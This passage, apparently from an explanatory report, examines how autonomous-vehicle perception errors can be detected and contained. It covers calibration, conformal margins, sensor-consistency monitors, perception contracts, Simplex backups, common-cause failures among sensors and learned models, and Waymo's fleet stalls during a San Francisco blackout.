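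Statistics over many outputs can reveal errors that no single value would. Suppose pedestrians normally make up 10 per cent of the objects that a city fleet detects in a day, and the share drops to 2 per cent after a software update. Every message is valid, but the drop suggests that the new detector is missing people, although snow could also have kept people indoors.

Ambiguity of this kind makes such checks hard to tune. Most machine-learning pipelines have some schema validation and still have many data errors, according to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes a validation system at Meta. Existing methods compare each new batch with the previous one or with a single summary of earlier ones. These methods raised too many false alerts even after Meta's engineers adapted them. Song (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, reports the same problem with text fields. A check based only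 on March's data might reject every date in April. To avoid this, Song infers a general pattern, such as a date format, from a large collection of other data.

A system also needs something to use in place of the data it rejects. Cloudflare has since adopted a rule it calls "fail stale," under which software that cannot read an update rejects it and keeps the last configuration that worked. Where that is impossible, engineers decide case by case whether the software should keep running with reduced functions or stop.

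A bot detector can fall back on old data because yesterday's list of traits is still mostly right. This works much less well for a car, because the last good object list soon becomes wrong. In half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres and a person walks 0.7 metres. None of these checks would have rejected the class "bicycle" in Tempe, which was valid but wrong.

### Passing uncertainty on

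An interface that passes on only a classifier's most likely class leaves out how close the decision was. It can instead pass on the probability of every class, and a range of positions rather than a single point. The planner then has to weigh these possibilities.

Suppose an object stands at the edge of the lane, and the classifier gives it a 60 per cent chance of being "other" and a 40 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. To keep the example simple, an "other" object will stay where it is, and a pedestrian is about to step into the lane. The penalty values are invented.

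| Action | Cost if "other" | Cost if pedestrian | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Slow down | 2 | 50 | 21.2 |
| Emergency stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A planner that receives only "other" keeps its speed, because that appears to carry no penalty, but one that receives both probabilities slows down. With these penalties, slowing down is better than keeping speed once the chance of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.2 per cent, while an emergency stop is best only above 79 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from small probabilities, which an interface with one answer per object discards.

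Small probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated. Developers can test this by collecting all the objects that the classifier gave a 40 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and checking whether about 40 per cent of them were pedestrians.

Now suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives the object at the kerb a 0.1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, when the true chance is 40 per cent. The planner calculates an expected loss of 1 for keeping speed and about 2 for slowing down, so it keeps speed. That choice is correct given the classifier's estimate, but the planner has no way to detect that the estimate is wrong.

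Confident wrong answers from a classifier create hazards, but Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) point out in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that hesitant right answers are also a problem, because they make a vehicle so cautious that it is less available for use. Their monitor therefore groups past examples by conditions such as weather, street type, time of day and image contrast, and learns in which groups perception tends to fail, rather than relying on the classifier's own probabilities. On their driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the vehicle available.

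Calibration takes comparatively little data, according to the National Academies. Online methods can adjust the probabilities as road conditions change, although they need the correct answers soon after each prediction. A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. If one object in ten is a pedestrian, a classifier that gives every object a 10 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish pedestrians from other objects.

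### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a safety margin with a known chance of being large enough. It works with any model, including one whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose engineers want the box around each pedestrian to contain the whole person 95 per cent of the time. They take 99 recorded pedestrians that played no part in training. For each one, they measure how far the predicted box would have to expand on every side to enclose the person. They then sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest and choose the one with rank

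k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of recorded cases, ε is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and ε = 0.05, k is 95. The table shows invented distances at three ranks and what they do to a box that was 0.6 metres wide.

| Coverage | Rank | Margin on each side | New width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90th | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 95% | 95th | 0.5 m | 1.6 m |
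| 99% | 99th | 1.8 m | 4.2 m |

For 95 per cent coverage, the car adds half a metre to each side of every box from then on. For 99 per cent, it would have to make the box around a single pedestrian wider than a traffic lane.

The guarantee assumes that the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 99. That person's error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95 in 100. With fewer than 19 recorded cases, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, and no finite margin has a 95 per cent guarantee.

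This argument does not show how well the boxes work for any particular kind of pedestrian. If people wheeling bicycles make up 5 per cent of pedestrians, the boxes could fail for every one of them and still meet the target. Adding a margin also enlarges only the boxes that the detector has drawn, so it does not help with pedestrians the detector missed.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. One set of 99 cases may give 92 per cent coverage and another 98. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, choose a stricter rank, so that at least 99 per cent of possible calibration sets would meet the target. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same type of guarantee for the regions a robot must avoid.

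The assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases is harder to satisfy. In fog, the calibrated distances may be far too small. Using the method can also break the assumption, because larger boxes change the robot's route and it then sees obstacles from new angles. Dixit and colleagues removed this problem by giving each calibration room a single score, the largest expansion needed from any of a fixed sample of viewpoints. The margin then holds whichever route the robot takes, but new rooms must still resemble the calibration rooms.

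They tested this on a four-legged robot that had to cross an 8-by-8-metre room with four to eight chairs in it. For a target of 85 per cent, scoring by the worst viewpoint gave a margin of 0.73 metres, while averaging over viewpoints gave 0.02 metres. In 30 arrangements of the chairs, the robot with the larger margin stayed safe 90 per cent of the time. With the smaller margin, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

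Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85 per cent figure, because a robot with a true rate of 80 per cent would do at least this well about 12 per cent of the time. The difference between the two margins is much stronger evidence, and it suggests that feedback between perception and route matters a great deal.

Margins of 0.73 metres would block much of a crowded room. Dixit and colleagues' software shrinks them by combining views, and keeps a spot marked as occupied only if every view so far has marked it. This is safe for objects that stay still, such as chairs, but on a road it could miss a pedestrian who steps into a spot that an earlier view showed as free.

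*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies conformal prediction to moving obstacles for a robot that balances on a ball. Its planner uses a separate margin for each future moment. The simplest predictor assumes that an obstacle keeps a constant velocity, and its error grows the further ahead it predicts because the obstacle may turn or change speed. For a car planning several seconds ahead, such margins could grow wide enough to fill the road.

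### Comparing sensors, frames and physics

A consistency monitor looks for contradictions between outputs that should agree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built one for Apollo, which produces four object lists, one each from camera, lidar and radar and one from sensor fusion, which makes six pairs. The monitor runs three tests on each pair, within the area that both cover:

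- Do the two lists contain the same number of objects?
- Are matching objects less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching objects have the same class?

A failed test shows that at least one list is wrong. Software then works out which combination of faults best explains all 18 results.

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulator on ten difficult scenes, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Most versions detected faults with precision above 90 per cent (the share of alarms that were real) and recall above 80 per cent (the share of faulty moments caught). Identifying the specific fault was harder, with one of the best methods reaching 85 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall.

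These scenes were designed to make perception fail. On ordinary drives, where faults are rarer, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a disagreement between camera and radar does not show which of them is wrong, which makes the faulty sensor difficult to identify. The paper proposes comparing each sensor's output with a forecast made from the preceding moments. If the camera departs from the forecast and the radar does not, the camera is more likely to be wrong. Antonante and colleagues also compared successive frames, and the precision of their best version in identifying faulty outputs rose from about 90 to 97 per cent. The Uber car in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, and those changes would have failed a test of this kind.

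Comparing frames reveals errors that come and go, but a steady error looks consistent from frame to frame. Trackers also fill the gaps in intermittent errors, as Zhang and colleagues noted, so a monitor that compares frames only after the tracker may find nothing wrong.

Another scene shows that comparing sensors works only when at least one of them detects the object. A deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds of braking to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Because their lists of detected objects agreed, the alarm stopped for a few metres, until the deer came back into the radar's view. In ten repeats with different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before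 the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

Knowledge of how objects behave can fill some of these gaps. Antonante and colleagues suggest extending the test to assume that an obstacle has probably not disappeared when it leaves a sensor's view. Another simple rule is to limit how fast each kind of object can plausibly move, since a detection of a pedestrian moving at 15 metres per second must be wrong.

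*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check that uses a physical simulation to calculate the radar reflections a vehicle would produce if it had the position, size and heading that a model predicted. The software compares these with the reflections the radar received, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. If the model predicted the wrong heading, the simulated reflections would be in the wrong places. The check cannot catch a vehicle that the model misses altogether, because it needs a predicted vehicle to simulate.

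### Contracts between stages

Unlike these checks, a contract between stages specifies how much error the next stage can tolerate. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a perception contract gives a range of permitted outputs for each true state of the world. Perception's output must stay within that range (conformance), and the controller must keep the car safe for every output in the range (correctness).

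For example, a contract might let the perception stage report the distance to the car ahead as anything from 15 per cent too short to 20 per cent too long. At a true distance of 20 metres, the controller then has to handle any report between 17 and 24 metres. Engineers can try to prove that it does by analysing the controller, without having to analyse the neural network. But they have to measure how well the network conforms to the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the idea to landing an aircraft by camera, measures conformance as the share of sampled cases in which the network's output falls within the allowed range.

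Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work backwards. *Pacti* (2023) does this for a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. The probability that the system behaves correctly towards a pedestrian must be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, or about 0.89 when d is 1. A separate calculation relates that probability to r, the rate at which perception recognises pedestrians. If the relation were 0.1 + 0.85r, to take a hypothetical case, r would have to be at least 93 per cent when d is 1. The contract sets a lower requirement for other objects, where errors do less harm.

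Nobody knows the true distance while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to work out which true distances could have produced the reported one. Under the contract in the example, a report of 20 metres could come from any true distance between 16.7 and 23.5 metres. The controller brakes as if the gap were 16.7 metres, the most dangerous case.

They tested this in a simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 combinations. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these runs took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

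Miao and colleagues found that perception had broken the contract in all 12 remaining failures. They had learned the permitted ranges from about 5,000 recorded examples, and on new data the true state fell within the range 91.2 per cent of the time. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. In 15 bad-weather runs with each of three controllers, the correction prevented failure in all 15 runs with one, 12 with another and 6 with the third. Some controllers evidently tolerate a broken contract better than others, even when all of them are safe with perfect perception.

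Yan and colleagues used their stability condition for imperfect perception, described earlier, to design a controller that accounts for perception errors. In their cruise-control test, the controller responds to both distance and relative speed while the perception system detects the car ahead. When the system misses the car, the controller stops using distance and responds more strongly to relative speed.

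They compared it with three common driving strategies over 500 runs each. When the rates in their model implied that perception missed the car ahead about 11 per cent of the time, all four strategies kept a stable distance. When the rates implied misses about 43 per cent of the time and the car ahead kept changing speed, only the new controller remained stable, and collisions occurred under the other strategies.

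To use this controller, engineers have to know the miss rates and the size of the noise in advance, although both vary with weather and light. The model also assumes that the controller can detect a miss and still has an estimate of relative speed during it. That is reasonable for a car the controller has been following for a minute, but not for a pedestrian the detector has never seen, because there is no signal that a miss has occurred.

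### The cost of false alarms and delay

A monitor's hardest task is to catch objects that the detector misses entirely. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames to estimate whether the detector has missed something in the current one. They tested it on 6,019 recorded frames of real driving. In 15 per cent of these, the detector had missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

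| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Other frames that it also flags | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

A monitor set to catch nine misses in ten would sound an alarm in about two-thirds of all frames, and a car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive. The alarms would also add little information, since an alarm sounded at random would be right 15 per cent of the time.

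The detector's own confidence did even worse. Yatbaz and colleagues flagged frames whose highest confidence score was low, and this performed worse than chance. The detector scores only the objects it detects, so the scores give no information about the ones it misses. Frames with a missed object also tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

Many of these misses would have been harmless, but a monitor can target the dangerous ones. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal signals of an end-to-end driving model. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10 per cent, the monitor caught a smaller share of collisions with objects the model had missed than of other collisions. It still caught some of them, so the internal signals contained some information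 about objects the model had failed to detect.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for confirmation, as Uber's software did for one second before braking. Suppose a monitor runs every 0.3 seconds, like the one for Apollo, and each check has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real fault. If the checks were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to 1 per cent, but the chance of catching a fault in a given pair of checks would fall to 64 per cent. At 50 km/h, the car would travel another 4 metres before it responded. In practice, requiring a second alarm prevents fewer false alarms than this, because whatever caused the first one is usually still there in the next frame.

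A mild first response avoids some of this delay. If a single alarm makes the car slow from 50 to 40 km/h, a false alarm adds a few seconds to the trip. If the alarm is real, the car's braking distance at 7 m/s² has already fallen from 13.8 to 8.8 metres.

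## Can an independent backup limit the damage?

In many designs, a second, simpler controller takes over after a check rejects an output. The backup's value depends largely on whether the fault that disabled the main controller can also affect it.

### A simple controller in reserve

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned model, runs the system most of the time. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify is safe, stands by. A decision module checks each proposed action from the first controller and switches to the second if the action might be unsafe. It can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

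According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this arrangement is meant to limit the learned controller's authority to situations where the conditions for safety still hold. It does not make the controller itself more trustworthy.

The difficult part is timing the switch. If the module waits until a collision is unavoidable, the simple controller cannot help, so the module must hand over control while the simple controller could still recover from anything the complex one might do before the next check.

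Suppose a car's module checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the complex controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² until the next check. At 50 km/h, the car could travel 1.4 metres before that check and another 2.8 metres before the brakes respond. It would then need 14.4 metres to stop at 7 m/s². The module therefore has to hand over when a stationary obstacle is 18.6 metres ahead. The table gives this distance for other speeds and for a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

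| Speed | Handover distance, dry road | Handover distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.9 m | 11.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 18.6 m | 29.4 m |
| 70 km/h | 33.8 m | 54.6 m |

The backup would not intervene in ordinary driving. For example, a controller might brake gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², and stop 2 metres short of the obstacle. It would start braking 34 metres away and never trigger the handover.

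How well the rule works depends on what its designers assume. If they assume a dry road and the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. If they always assume a wet road, the module often takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a general limit of the design, because a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the states from which the backup can recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers also have to work out a new rule for each application.

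### A backup with its own view of the road

The calculation above assumes that the module has an accurate distance to the obstacle. If it reads that distance from the same object list as the complex controller, neither will respond to a pedestrian missing from the list. The module then treats the road as clear and never switches to the backup controller, even though the switching rule and the backup controller are both correct.

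The backup therefore needs its own path from the sensors. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a design for obstacle detection. An algorithm with no learned parts looks for obstacles in the lidar points and stops the car if the learned system has missed one. The algorithm does not classify obstacles, so a misclassification cannot affect it.

Engineers can calculate which obstacles this algorithm is certain to detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x qualifies if

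y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. To take invented values, let k be 0.01 and b 0.2 metres. Detection is then certain for a child 1 metre tall up to 80 metres away, but for a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only up to 10 metres. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at 36 km/h or less. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

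*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a learned system's outputs a backup can use without losing its guarantee, and concludes that it must not use any from a learned stage that comes before the one it protects. Suppose a filter that removes raindrops from the lidar data feeds both the learned detector and the backup, and that it also removes some of the points on a pedestrian. Let f₁ be the probability that a detector failure leads to a wrong action, and f₃ the probability that the filter's fault also disables the backup. Once the filter has caused the detector to fail, the whole system fails with probability f₁·f₃, which is 45 per cent if f₁ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5. If the backup does not use the filter, the probability is zero.

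They allow it to use outputs from a separate branch, such as lane detection, which can show that an obstacle is in the next lane. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. But "separate" means only that neither output feeds the other. In their test, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single cause could still make both wrong.

For that test, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the learned model behaved as if it had missed a parked obstacle. They ran each combination ten times in a simulator.

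| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With lidar backup | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lidar backup and lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The backup prevented every collision, but without lane information it stopped the car in nine of ten runs for an obstacle the car could have passed. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the backup send the obstacle's position to the planner before taking control. The planner then found a way around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

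Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 per cent. The formal guarantee is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is a commercial example of an independent backup, with its own detection software and often its own radar. The braking system protects against errors in the main system only while it is on, and Uber had switched off Volvo's version before the Tempe crash.

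### When both channels fail together

Suppose a car has two detection channels, each of which misses 1 object in 1,000. If they fail independently, they both miss the same object once in a million. Engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that a share c of each channel's misses affects both channels. If each channel's miss rate is p, the probability that both miss an object is

c·p + ((1 − c)·p)²

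| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

If common causes account for 5 per cent of each channel's misses, both channels miss together about 50 times as often as the independent calculation suggests, and common causes account for 98 per cent of these joint misses. A third channel would barely help if the same causes affected it. Finding out what the joint misses have in common would be more useful.

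Identical copies of software are the extreme case, since they all contain the same mistakes. According to *GURU* (2026), these shared faults are the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants with digital controls, and the established defence is to design the copies differently. For a car, the obvious way to do this is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recorded drives and noted which of 187,544 objects each one found. The table is calculated from their counts, and its fourth column is the product of the second and third.

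| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 metres, adding lidar to a camera cuts misses by almost three-quarters. But the two detectors miss the same object nearly twice as often as independent ones would. Distance makes objects harder for both to detect, but it cannot be the only common cause, because the excess of shared misses appears in every distance band. Another likely cause is that some objects are hidden behind others.

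The miss rates overstate the danger. They come from single frames, and a tracker would fill in many of the missed detections. Cao and colleagues also counted an object as missed if the detector found it but placed it too inaccurately.

Other common causes include reflective and transparent objects, which are a hazard for both cameras and lidar, according to research reviewed in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024). *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software faults that freeze or delay the data before sensor fusion, and external disturbances that combine with a worn or slightly displaced sensor. Such a combination can look like ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may miss it.

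### Separately written programs

In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming to make conventional software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system accepts the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time.

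In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so that their statistical test implies for independent failures. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Others had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams did not prevent such faults.

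A second program would still have helped a great deal. On average, one program failed about 700 times in a million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together 0.4 times. Adding a second program would therefore have made failure about 50 times rarer, compared with nearly 2,000 times rarer under independence.

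The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might still work but could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticized the results, and Knight and Leveson later responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Testing cannot easily show whether a particular system and its backup fail independently. To be 95 per cent confident that both fail together in fewer than one in a million cases, engineers would need about three million test cases with no joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software requires.

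Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. These versions help less if the models that write them tend to make the same mistakes.

### Shared errors among learned models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a better backup.

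Larger groups have the same problem. A panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Measuring only pairs can therefore understate the risk that a whole group fails together. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may have a wrong answer key, which would make every model appear to fail.

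A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows when correlation matters most. If two channels err at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.05 gives the same 1 in 20,000 as before. The first term is negligible at such low rates, so the result depends almost entirely on the correlation.

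At high error rates, the first term matters more. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. Accuracy is at least as important as diversity for models that are often wrong, but diversity matters more for a channel that misses only one pedestrian in 1,000.

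All these measurements concern language models answering questions. They are suggestive for driving, but the camera and lidar results are more direct evidence.

### Releasing and switching off one part at a time

A new model can also be a common cause of failure, because an update puts any fault in the model into every vehicle at once. Companies can limit this by releasing the update to a few vehicles first. They can also run the new model alongside the old one without letting it control anything, and study cases where the two disagree. Simplex began partly as a way to test new controllers safely, with the old one ready to take over.

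The small first stage of a staged release reveals common faults quickly but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day with the new software. If a fault causes an incident once every 100,000 miles on average, the cars have a 95 per cent chance of at least one incident within 30 days. If it causes one every 10 million miles, they need more than eight years to reach the same chance. By Cruise's estimate, the defect behind the dragging in San Francisco was at least that rare, so a staged release would probably not have revealed it.

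An off switch for a single function helps after a fault has appeared. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in 2026 after several of its cars behaved erratically in construction zones, but continued to drive on city streets. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company was about to return after a six-week recall and a software update. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that California ordered it off freeways again in November, following what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The switch limited where the cars could do harm without requiring the fault to be fixed first, and the update had evidently not removed every problem.

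A function can be hard to switch off if other stages rely on it. A self-driving car can avoid freeways because its route planner has alternatives, but it cannot drive without a tracker. Switching off the tracker would require a replacement or a safe way to stop the car.

### Can safeguards make accidents more likely?

Every backup adds parts that can fail and connections that people may not foresee. Perrow considered this one reason safety devices could not eliminate accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. One of his examples is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. Its designers had added metal plates as a safety measure in case fuel melted. In 1966, a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

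The presence of one safeguard can also become a reason to weaken another, as with Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Its operators need freedom to investigate surprises, but they must also respond immediately, following procedures set in advance. He thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

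Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had operated with very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping responsibilities and letting whoever knows most about the problem take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing. An organisation can therefore combine strict procedures with local judgement.

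Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable does not specify how often they will happen, so his supporters can treat a long safe record as luck. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had done well, so it is hard to know whether others with the same habits had done badly. Dulac and colleagues also object that reliability and safety are different properties.

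The two positions have similar practical consequences for a pipeline designer. A backup is most useful when it is simple and shares little with the system it protects. Each shared input makes the backup less independent and adds another interaction that somebody has to understand.

### Stopping as a fallback

The simplest fallback for a car is to stop and ask for help. This can work well for one car, but it creates a different problem when many cars do it at the same time.

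On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and the delays contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets.

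Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. The company's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that most cars drove on without trouble early in this blackout, according to The Voice SF. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests overloaded the remote staff.

A backlog can form suddenly. In an example with invented numbers, staff can answer four requests a minute from cars. If one request arrives each minute, there is almost no waiting. If six arrive each minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

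This was a load cascade like those in power grids. It did not require any car to misclassify anything, and each request was reasonable by itself. All the cars relied on the same remote staff as a backup, and the power cut was a common cause that made many cars need help at once. Tests of a single car would not have revealed the problem.

The overload also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Clearing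 them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests to staff. This reduces the load on the staff, but it also removes a check that the company once thought necessary and makes the cars' new behaviour depend on accurate information about power cuts.

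The case partly supports both sides of the argument about accidents. A precaution interacted with a rare event in a way the company had not prepared for, as Perrow would expect. But Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. A company that monitored the queue's length could have paused the service sooner. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the congestion its cars caused.

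Similar problems have continued. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stranded in traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there in November when cars stopped on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

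### What standards and the law require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It lets developers split a strict safety requirement into less strict requirements on two components, but only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent, so they have to look for causes that could make both fail. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a perception system that misjudges an unusual object. The errors in Tempe were largely of this second type.

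According to Bansal and colleagues, ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C prohibit a safety layer from using information from learned models that nobody can verify. Their own design relaxes this rule for outputs such as lane detection.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. It sets no numerical failure rate and no test for whether a backup is independent.

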